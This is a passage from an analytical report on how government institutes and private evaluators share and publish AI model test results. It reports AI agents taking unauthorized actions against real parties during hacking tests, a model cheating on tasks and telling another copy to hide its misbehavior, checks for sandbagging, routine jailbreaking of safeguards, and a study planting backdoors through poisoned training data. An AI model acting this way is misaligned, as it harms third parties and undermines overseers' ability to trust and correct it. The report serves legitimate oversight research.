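Pooling its findings lets UK AISI tell the public how fast dangerous abilities are growing without exposing any one company, which makes it easier for companies to keep cooperating. But readers cannot use pooled findings to check a developer's claims about its own model, and checking such claims is one of the jobs UK AISI assigns to outside evaluators.

UK AISI also writes research papers with developers. In October 2025 it published a study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The researchers found that about 250 corrupted documents were enough to plant a hidden flaw in a language model, whether the model was small or many times larger. They trained the models specially for the experiment, so the paper described a general weakness without evaluating a commercial product. Joint authorship gives the developer a say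 in the text, which is reasonable for shared research but would be a drawback in an independent test report.

Some of UK AISI's reporting goes to ministers first. Its two heads, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), briefed the prime minister on growing risks in the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which UK AISI published on November 30, 2026, at his request. Two days earlier, Burnham had also spoken to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chair. According to the government's account, he asked what they were seeing in their own research. The account does not mention him passing on any UK AISI results.

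### The disclosure of August 2026

UK AISI's fastest known publication was about an accident in its own testing. In late July 2026, it was measuring the hacking skills of seven models, with internet access on and some of the developers' safeguards off. In 10 of 122 test runs, AI agents took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm.

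The public accounts allow a partial timeline of who learned of it:

| Who | When |
|---|---|
| UK AISI's security and testing teams | Morning of July 28 |
| The National Cyber Security Centre and other authorities | July 28 |
| GitHub, the software-hosting site where much of the activity took place | Before publication on August 4; exact date not public |
| Other affected parties | By August 4 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | By August 4; exact date not public |
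| METR, as prospective independent reviewer | By August 4 |
| The public | August 4 |

The authorities were briefed the same day, according to UK AISI's technical report, as relayed in Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. Ollie Whitehouse, the National Cyber Security Centre's technology chief, then warned publicly that detecting an incident afterward "will not be enough", as quoted in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026).

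The entry for the two developers is the least precise. UK AISI wrote on August 4 that it would "continue to work closely" with both companies on the investigation, so they knew by then. The institute did not say whether it told them within hours or days, whom it contacted, or whether either company's directors learned of it. It is also unclear whether the companies saw the text before publication or could ask for changes.

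The disclosure named both models and described what they had done with safeguards off, a kind of finding that usually stays confidential. It is not a good guide to UK AISI's ordinary practice, because outsiders had encountered the agents and might have gone public themselves, and because much of the fault lay with the institute. UK AISI admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. Because it was reporting partly on its own mistakes, it planned to have METR review the incident independently, though the two had not yet agreed on the scope.

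UK AISI and Anthropic published more detail in separate reports on October 23. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the transcripts of all nine Mythos 5 runs that had gone wrong, so Anthropic had the full record of those runs, either from UK AISI or from its own logs. With separate reports, each organization could give its own interpretation of the evidence, and readers could compare the two.

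## Delivery and publication in the Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 tests

In late 2024, US AISI and UK AISI published joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both companies had signed agreements with US AISI that August. Before these reports, the public had sometimes learned that a pre-deployment test had taken place, but not what the testers had found. In the spring of 2024, for example, UK AISI wrote that it had tested a frontier model before deployment and would "share more in due course". With the Sonnet report, the two institutes shared results of parallel pre-deployment tests for the first time, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024).

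### What the institutes tested and found

Both tests covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and the Sonnet test also covered the strength of the model's safeguards. US AISI and UK AISI ran their tests separately but worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings. Before running the full set of tasks, the testers ran practice tasks, read the results by hand and fixed faults in their own software that might have limited the model's performance. Some faults remained after the full o1 run, so they made more repairs and ran everything again (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

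The institutes compared each model with "reference models" that were already public. For hacking, US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from professional-level competitions. In each challenge, the model has to break into a system and find a hidden string of text. A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded in any of ten attempts. The upgraded Sonnet solved 13 challenges (32.5%) and the best reference model solved 14 (35%), a difference US AISI considered smaller than its measurement error. o1 solved 18 (45%), compared with 14 (35%) for the best reference model. It solved every challenge that any reference model solved and three more, all in cryptography.

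These are historical results and no guide to current models. The main scores were as follows, with the best reference model's score in parentheses:

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US AISI, Cybench hacking challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK AISI, hacking at "technical non-expert" level | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| UK AISI, hacking at "cybersecurity apprentice" level | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
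| US AISI, improving machine learning models | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK AISI, software engineering | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK AISI, general reasoning | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

Small differences in these scores mean little. The upgraded Sonnet was also a reference model in the o1 test, where it scored 35% on Cybench and 46% on apprentice-level tasks, compared with 32.5% and 36% a month earlier. UK AISI had only 13 or 14 apprentice-level tasks, so one more success raises the score by seven or eight points. The o1 report is also inconsistent about o1's own apprentice-level score. Its opening summary gives 46%, the same as the best reference model, but its detailed results and NIST's web page give 36%.

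In biology, US AISI used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. The upgraded Sonnet did worse than human experts on most question sets, but slightly outperformed them on DNA and protein sequences when it could use software tools. o1 performed about as well as the best reference models.

The most unfavorable finding was that both institutes could routinely circumvent the safeguards of the Sonnet version they tested by using jailbreaks, some of them publicly known. Without a jailbreak, the model gave no useful help with 98% of US AISI's harmful requests. The institutes added that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other AI systems. To grade the answers, US AISI used a non-public version of Sonnet that did not refuse harmful requests, so it evidently had access to more than the product Anthropic was about to sell.

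### Who received the findings, and when

In the Sonnet report, US AISI and UK AISI wrote that they "shared their initial findings with Anthropic prior to the model's release". The o1 report contains the same statement about OpenAI. The institutes did not name an employee, committee or board as the recipient anywhere in either report. The findings could have gone to a researcher who arranged the testers' access, to the executive who approved the launch, or to both. It is unknown whether any director received them.

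It is also unclear what the "initial findings" were. They could have been a table of scores, a briefing or a draft report. US AISI and UK AISI's shorter summaries on NIST's website, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, omit the word "initial" and say that the developer received "the findings" before release. MLex used the same wording for Sonnet. The technical reports are more precise on this point, so they are better evidence. At launch, each developer had preliminary results, but perhaps not everything that the institutes later published.

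The time between delivery and release is also unknown. Anthropic could have strengthened the model's defenses if it learned of the jailbreaks three weeks before the launch, but the evening before, it could have done little except postpone. The institutes described their period of access only as "limited". They listed preparing a report as the last step of their work during that period, so they had probably written something before each release. That document may have differed from the published one, and they did not say whether the developer received it.

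According to US AISI and UK AISI, hacking experts from the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of attempts at the challenges by o1 and the reference models. They gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were and what the models' strengths and limits might mean for real-world tasks "of concern". These experts saw far more detail than the public, and the report includes no separate account of their opinions.

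NIST's web summary adds that experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests, but it is unclear whether they read transcripts. All these bodies had joined US AISI's TRAINS Taskforce the month before. The institutes did not say whether OpenAI had agreed to these readers or whether the experts did their reading before the release.

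For the Sonnet test, UK AISI also consulted the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on the wording of a private set of harmful requests. This is not evidence that the ministry saw the model's answers.

### The weeks between release and publication

Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet on October 22, 2024, and the institutes published their report 28 days later, on November 19. One passage in the report gives the release date as October 10, evidently by mistake, since the report's introduction and Anthropic's launch announcement both give October 22. OpenAI released o1 on December 5, and the institutes published their report on it 13 days later, on December 18.

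During the 28 days, Sonnet's users could learn from Anthropic that both governments had tested the model, but they could not learn how it had scored, that the testers had routinely circumvented its safeguards, or that Anthropic had received findings before the launch. A business that built a customer service tool on Sonnet in early November might have added its own filters if it had known about the circumvention. It could have guessed at the weakness from published research on other models, but a government test of almost the same product would have been much stronger evidence.

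The wait was shorter for o1, but the public again lacked useful information. Until December 18, it did not know that o1 had beaten every reference model on Cybench, that the tested version lacked some of the planned safeguards, or that NSA experts had studied its transcripts.

The institutes did not explain either delay. They may have needed time for final checks, clearance by two governments or comments from the developer. The o1 report reuses much of the Sonnet report's structure and wording, which may be why it appeared in less than half the time. The developers could have told the public something on launch day, unless their agreements prevented it.

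### What the developers published about the tests

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), mentions the joint testing in one sentence and gives no results. The next sentence gives Anthropic's own conclusion, which the institutes had not endorsed, that its ASL-2 standard remained appropriate for the model. ASL-2 is a tier of protections below ASL-3, which Anthropic reserves for more dangerous models.

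A longer technical document, Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, mentions the joint tests twice, again without results. Anthropic dated it to the day of release. It does include Anthropic's own tests of how the model handled harmful requests:

- The upgraded Sonnet correctly refused 89.2% of a set of toxic prompts, down from 96.4% for its predecessor. Its wrongful refusals of harmless prompts fell from 11% to 5.3% on one test but rose from 1.7% to 4.3% on another.
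- Anthropic's red team, the staff who attack a model to find its weaknesses, found slightly less harmful output overall than from the predecessor. The model still struggled with requests framed as fiction or role-play.
- Anthropic had trained the model to recognize adversarial prompts and reported that it had become better at this.

This is consistent with the joint report, because a model can improve and still be easy to jailbreak. UK AISI found that some attacks worked less well on the upgraded Sonnet than on its predecessor, while another worked better. Someone who read only Anthropic's addendum would have learned about the improvement but not how often a determined attacker could succeed.

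The joint finding on safeguards doesn't undermine the ASL-2 decision either, because Anthropic based that decision on its judgment that the model lacked the abilities that would require ASL-3 protections. Getting around a model's refusals is less dangerous if the model cannot give much help with a catastrophic attack.

OpenAI was more explicit about what it had left out. OpenAI (2024) wrote in o1's system card that the two institutes had evaluated a version of the model, and that these evaluations were "not included in this report". The card does summarize the findings of Apollo Research and METR and link to their full reports. OpenAI gave no reason for treating the institutes differently. The institutes may have wanted to publish first, or their results may not have been ready for publication.

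The omission mattered most for hacking, where US AISI found that o1 did better than o1-preview, an earlier model in the same series, and OpenAI found that it did not. In US AISI's test on Cybench, o1 scored 45% and o1-preview scored 35%. OpenAI tested o1 on more than a hundred challenges from hacking competitions. o1 solved 13% of both the college-level and the professional challenges, while o1-preview solved 25% and 16%. OpenAI concluded that o1 performed comparably to o1-preview or worse.

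The two teams used different challenges and different versions of o1, which may account for the disagreement. OpenAI also allowed up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt, while US AISI allowed up to 100 messages. US AISI observed that o1 kept solving more challenges as it was given more messages, even after the other models' results had leveled off, so the longer limit may have favored o1.

OpenAI rated o1's cybersecurity risk as low, saying the model did not advance real-world hacking enough to reach the medium threshold. The US result does not refute this rating, since solving three additional cryptography puzzles does not show that a model can attack a real company. But the result was relevant evidence, and outsiders trying to judge the rating on December 5 did not have it.

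According to the system card, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the company's own tests for catastrophic risks and set the risk ratings. The group would have been a natural recipient for the institutes' findings as well, but OpenAI did not mention whether the group received them. Anthropic's documents don't indicate who might have read the findings.

### What the institutes left out

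UK AISI tested both models in biology but published none of the results, writing in each report that it was not publishing them "at this time". NIST updated its web summary of the Sonnet test in March 2025, and the summary still includes that statement. US AISI could publish its biology results more easily because it had used a public set of questions about ordinary research and had not tested knowledge of biological weapons. UK AISI may have tested more dangerous knowledge, but it did not explain why it withheld its results or make clear whether the developers received them.

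The institutes identified their jailbreaks only by labels such as "Attack 1A", so readers could learn that Sonnet's safeguards had failed without learning how to defeat them.

The institutes published nothing on o1's safeguards, probably because the version they tested "did not have the full set of mitigations" planned for the public release. Testing unfinished safeguards would have revealed little about the finished product. The public had to rely on OpenAI's system card, which reported the results of a jailbreaking contest that OpenAI organized with Gray Swan, an AI security company. About 6% of attempts to get harmful text out of o1 succeeded, compared with about 3.5% for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

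Testing an unfinished version also makes the other o1 scores harder to interpret. The missing safeguards may have raised them, but this version had trouble using software tools, which could have lowered them. US AISI and UK AISI wrote that a version better optimized for tool use might do better on many of the tests. OpenAI's own risk tests, by contrast, included a near-final version with its safeguards in place.

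The o1 report also includes a finding about o1-preview. In additional testing, that model had warned users when a hacking technique might trigger security alerts and advised them on how to avoid triggering them. UK AISI mentioned this in passing, three months after OpenAI released o1-preview, and did not say when the testing took place or whether OpenAI had received the result.

Neither report describes a developer reviewing, editing or delaying a draft, so there is only indirect evidence about who controlled publication. The institutes published the finding about Sonnet's safeguards under the product's name. Anthropic is unlikely to have chosen to publicize that finding, so it probably either had no veto or decided not to use one. The o1 report contains nothing as embarrassing, so it is weaker evidence about OpenAI's control over publication.

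### What the disclaimer means for a director

Both reports carry a disclaimer that the results do not indicate whether a model is "safe or appropriate for release". US AISI and UK AISI described their findings as preliminary and partial, and wrote that judging a model's risks also requires evidence they had not collected.

A director who reads such a report therefore cannot treat it as official clearance. Sonnet's Cybench score suggests only that, on challenges of that kind, releasing it would have added little to what hackers could already do with public models. The tests were also short, and the institutes spent much less on them than it would have cost to have people do the same tasks. They warned that the results might understate what the models could achieve with more resources. UK AISI wrote that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's hacking abilities in the time available.

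The disclaimer also means that a director could not infer from the jailbreaks alone that Anthropic should have held Sonnet back. Developers have defenses outside the model, such as suspending abusive accounts, and the institutes did not test them.

The reports are more useful to a director as a source of questions for management. A director at OpenAI could have asked how the version the institutes tested differed from the one being released, and whether anyone had tested the finished safeguards. A director at Anthropic could have asked what the staff had changed after learning of the jailbreaks, and what UK AISI had found in biology. But the published reports came out two to four weeks after the launches. A director would have needed the initial findings, or an accurate summary from management, to ask these questions while the answers could still affect the release.

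## What private evaluators' contracts allow them to say

Readers of the joint reports have to guess whether Anthropic or OpenAI could edit them. METR has been more open, and attaches notes to its reports that describe what it promised the developer and what the developer could have blocked. The notes are weaker evidence than the contracts would be, but fairly credible, since METR gains nothing by exaggerating the limits on its independence.

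### Payment and access

METR takes no payment for evaluating models, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. Donors, including UK AISI, fund it, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. METR reported in August 2026, in a post listed among its *Updates*, that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

METR charges developers no fee, but it accepts free tokens, the units developers use to measure model usage. METR describes the supply as significant and uses it for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A developer that disliked a report could stop supplying tokens. It could also withhold its next model from METR, as it could from UK AISI.

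Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. A month after that October post, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations, including Goodfire, which analyzes the internal workings of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that Goodfire's part looked much like contract work. Mowshowitz also relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. An evaluator may find it hard to speak bluntly about a company that might buy it.

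### METR's report on GPT-5

METR published its report on GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, the day OpenAI released the model. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that METR's work took three weeks, that it had shared "all requested key background information about the model", and that METR had "access to reasoning traces in some assessments". Reasoning traces are the notes a model writes to itself before it answers. METR used them to check whether GPT-5 was sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on a test than it could. An automated monitor found no clear evidence of sandbagging in 789 runs, but people who read some of the traces found that GPT-5 sometimes recognized it was being tested. Apollo Research, which tested the same model for deception, also saw its reasoning, but OpenAI capped the rate of access.

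METR got some of the background information through an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about matters it could not test from outside. One question was whether OpenAI's training had put direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and OpenAI answered that it had not. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

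OpenAI reviewed the report before publication. According to a LessWrong comment by Lucas Sato, a METR employee, METR redacted details and exact wording of the checklist, some longer extracts from the reasoning traces, and some context about an interim report. Sato wrote that the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that "we think it's reasonable for this review to occur" for a public document that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

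OpenAI received the interim report on August 1, six days before the launch, which left little time to change the model. According to the system card, METR noted that if it had found significant risks, the best time to act would have passed before it got access. The risks METR was studying can arise well before a model's release, because employees can use it inside the company and thieves can steal it.

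### What OpenAI could have blocked

METR gave a fuller account of OpenAI's review powers in November 2025, when it reported on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. METR had worked under what it called a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team "required review and approval of this post". METR and OpenAI had informally agreed that the team would check only for confidential information and intellectual property. METR wrote that it had not changed its conclusions or tone in response to the review.

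OpenAI could legally have gone further. METR warned that the company had "the legal right to block" any conclusion about risk that METR had drawn from confidential material, and told readers not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR was free to publish anything that required only access that had since become public. Once OpenAI had released the model, for example, METR could have run its coding tests as an ordinary customer and reported the scores. OpenAI's right to block therefore applied to conclusions based on the evidence that outsiders were least able to reproduce, such as OpenAI's answers about how it had trained the model.

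In the same report, METR projected how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months. To do this, it had to assume how long OpenAI might have been using similar models internally before releasing them, and it chose 60 days. OpenAI later gave METR confidential information on this point, but METR told readers only that it was now more confident and that its final estimate was justified. Nobody outside the two organizations can check how close the 60-day assumption was to the real figure.

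The schedule was tight too. METR received the final version of the model on November 7. On November 12, it learned that a bug might have affected the model and that METR should ideally rerun the tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14 and published on November 19. It did not independently verify OpenAI's answers to the checklist.

In June 2026 METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on nearly the same terms. METR (2026) repeated the note on independence almost word for word, including the passage about OpenAI's legal right. METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It estimated that the model had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, or more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success, though METR does not consider its tests reliable in that higher range.

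METR also described incidents, which OpenAI had told it about, in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. OpenAI could probably have kept these incidents out of the report but did not. But METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, so OpenAI never had to decide whether to approve a report that contradicted its case for release.

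### Anthropic's veto over a critical review

In the spring of 2026, METR reviewed a risk argument for Anthropic instead of testing a model. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher.

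METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found Anthropic's employee survey to be inadequate evidence. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero. Anthropic also asked the five employees whose first answers implied more risk to clarify, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR published this and called Anthropic's summary inaccurate.

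METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for different reasons. Its own tests suggested this, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research.

A mutual nondisclosure agreement covered the work. Anthropic reviewed the text before publication, mainly so that it could redact sensitive information. It redacted nothing, and METR could have told readers if it had. Anthropic also had a general power to veto publication. METR attributed this to the review process still being a pilot, and wants to eliminate the veto in future. Throughout the process, Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was doing a review. This gave Anthropic a reason not to use the veto, because outsiders might have noticed if the review never appeared.

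The review came too late to affect the launch, but Anthropic had ample time to respond to the criticism. METR received the confidential material on March 6, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14, and delivered two final versions on April 27. In one, METR assessed the Risk Report as it stood, and in the other it took account of corrections it expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) published both on May 8 and recommended the original, so the mistake remained on record despite the corrections.

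### Apollo's terms at OpenAI

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, which Apollo announced on November 16, 2026, limits OpenAI's power over publication more explicitly. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert the company's control over them. Apollo will publish two reports. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

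A separate rule covers what OpenAI employees tell Apollo's team. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from one engineer's mistaken or careless remark. But if an employee knows of a problem that left no written trace, OpenAI can keep the substance out of the report by refusing to attest to it.

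OpenAI's arrangements with two of the other organizations it signed with differ in their intended audience. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, meant to inform both the company and the public. OpenAI named its own researchers as the primary audience for Goodfire's work, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for the pilots, covering attestation, dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and disclosure periods.

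Critics focused on access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September to give outside researchers "employee level" access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than that. Apollo's publication terms look stronger than those METR had in June, but they are still only promises, and the pilot is too new to show how OpenAI will treat a finding it dislikes.

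The answers to the five questions for three of these arrangements are as follows:

| | METR on GPT-5 (2025) | METR's review for Anthropic (2026) | Apollo at OpenAI (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | OpenAI; office unknown | Anthropic staff; office unknown | OpenAI and the public; office unknown |
| Timing | Interim report six days before release | First written disagreements on March 25, after release | Two reports planned; delivery dates unknown |
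| Confidentiality | Checklist details and some reasoning traces withheld | Mutual nondisclosure agreement | Confidential information, and employees' statements without attestation |
| Publication control | Review by OpenAI, with redactions | Redaction and a general veto, both unused | Redaction, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| Board receipt | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

In its 2025 and 2026 notes, METR identified no OpenAI readers other than the communications and legal staff who cleared the text. These staff are well placed to spot trade secrets, but they don't normally decide whether a model is safe to release.

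### Four strengths of control

A developer can control publication in four ways: by checking for confidential material, checking facts, approving the text, or vetoing publication. The differences are clearest when an evaluator disagrees with the developer and cannot show why. For example, an evaluator might conclude from the developer's confidential training records that a model has learned to hide its mistakes, while the developer maintains that the risk is low.

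If the company may only check for confidential material, it can remove the records but not the conclusion. The evaluator can still write that it considers the risk higher than the company does, on evidence it cannot publish. Readers would know that the two disagree but could not judge who is right. However, a company could argue that the conclusion is itself confidential because it reveals what is in the records, and if that argument succeeds, the company can block the conclusion too. Apollo's right to explain the effect of redactions is useful here, because readers would at least know that something important was missing.

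A company that checks a report's facts can point out errors, but the evaluator decides whether to correct them. Such checks usually improve the report. But if the company says the evaluator has misread the records, the evaluator may have no independent way to verify that. METR had a mild version of this problem with Anthropic's survey. It saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed the five employees to change their answers, but it had received only summaries of the conversations with them.

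A company with the right to approve an evaluator's report has power over the wording. After a few rounds of seemingly minor edits, "We disagree" can become "we would welcome further evidence". OpenAI's legal team formally had this power over METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers cannot detect softened wording by themselves, so METR's statement that it had not changed its conclusions or tone is valuable.

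A company with a veto can keep the whole disagreement private, and the public may not even know that an evaluation took place unless the evaluator is free to mention it. An evaluator who fears a veto may also write a milder draft, so the fact that Anthropic did not use its veto is only limited evidence that the power was harmless. METR's review is stronger evidence because it was critical and included a private fact that contradicted Anthropic's published account. But METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion, and a review that found Opus 4.6 dangerous would have been a harder test of Anthropic's restraint.

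A developer can also handle hidden evidence by letting an outsider compare the public text with the full version. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of its report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic also shared an unredacted version, covers the redactions as well as the argument. Readers then have to trust METR's judgment of what is missing, rather than having only Anthropic's to rely on.

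### Reasons for review, and proposals for standard terms

Developers give practical reasons for reviewing reports. Anthropic wrote that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing resources and training. The principles OpenAI issued for outside assessors in September 2026 include time to fix the problems they find before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Publishing a working jailbreak before the developer has blocked it would help attackers, but delaying publication can also keep an embarrassing result out of the news until after a launch.

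In its note on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR called it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for accidental disclosures, and said it was valuable for developers to be able to share technical details in confidence. It also welcomed being able to try out methods without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. It does object to developers' wider power to block a report.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science of losing control of AI is too immature for the public to rely on opaque judgments. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might undermine human control, so other researchers need the evidence to work out what the standards should be. On this view, an evaluator who could publish only a conclusion in the hard case would give the public too little, even if no one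 could veto publication.

Evaluators have also proposed minimum terms for testing, including how long it should last. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, advises in its AEF-1 standard that evaluations of substantially new systems often need at least 20 business days, or about four weeks. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a collection of testing timelines by miclchen, includes the passage. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses the same figure. METR's three weeks with GPT-5 fell short of it, and METR had the final version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for only a week before sending its preliminary report. Too little time can prevent an evaluator from reporting conclusions as effectively as a contract can. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant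 time to develop.

METR proposes that developers be able to redact sensitive information from a report but not veto its publication. Anthropic may have moved toward this. In October 2026 it gave a METR team employee-like access and announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. If Anthropic kept no other power over publication, it has accepted the limit METR asked for in May.

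Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic summarizes it, the pledge concerns whom companies work with, so a company could keep it while holding a veto over the resulting report.

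## When the US government keeps the results secret

Government secrecy has covered more of American model testing since June 2, 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Developers cannot waive this secrecy, though they can waive their own powers over METR's and Apollo's reports.

### What the order makes secret

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a testing process and a framework for access to models. NIST, the standards agency that had started the work, had only a consulting role, so security agencies took the lead.

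Officials use a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how well AI models can hack and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", a determination that the order assigns to the NSA's director. The order gives no figure for the threshold. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* described the threshold itself as classified. If so, a developer might not know how close its model was to the threshold until officials chose to tell it.

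Under the order, agencies are to share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The order does not set a deadline for sharing them, or specify who decides what is appropriate and whether a developer gets its full results or only a verdict.

The framework for access is voluntary. It is meant to let developers do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered
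- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that will get the model early

The 30 days are counted back from the developer's planned release to these partners. Some press accounts mistakenly count them back from the public release. A developer that planned to give a model to a group of banks on September 1 could give officials access from August 2, and the public might not get the model until much later. Thirty days is the maximum, so a two-day review would be consistent with the order.

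The framework must set "appropriate" requirements for the government's access, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These requirements mainly protect the developer from leaks, theft and misuse by people on the government's side, and they do not require the government to report back.

Before the order, CAISI could publish an unclassified result whenever it and the developer agreed, and classification removes that option. The order did not take away any public right to see results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had not provided for public transparency.

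### The halt to CAISI's reports

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI as national security concerns grew. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relays an account, based on several people familiar with the matter, that the administration had directed the center to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models. The text of the direction is not public. These accounts give no reason other than national security and do not explain what harm a published report had done or might do.

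Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, the two White House officials who reportedly help manage the center. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. Budd did not oppose classified testing. He praised the NSA's expertise, proposed that it work with CAISI, and asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

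Budd also interpreted the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers. The text only has the director determine which models are covered, so Budd's reading is possible but not certain.

CAISI has since published again, but only about some models. NIST's list of the center's publications includes assessments of three Chinese models released after the reported halt: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Two guidance documents followed. ABC News's statement in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad.

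It is much closer to the truth for American models. The summaries on NIST's list mention no test report on a named US developer's model since the joint reports of 2024. The closest is the September 2025 post about security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic. Either the June direction never applied to Chinese models or the White House later relaxed it for them. There is no public evidence that Budd's letter was the reason.

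### Named Chinese models and unnamed American ones

Like UK AISI, CAISI doesn't need an access agreement to test a model whose weights anyone can download. In May 2026, for example, it published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro and found the model about eight months behind the leading American ones, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

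*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23, before the model's weights came out. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had released the model on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

One of these was ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn a known flaw in the software behind the Chrome browser into a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The institutes also used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. Breaking into it requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

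| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench, tasks with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| "The Last Ones", average step reached | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The institutes also reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and that it completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten tries. They cautioned that the network had no active defenders.

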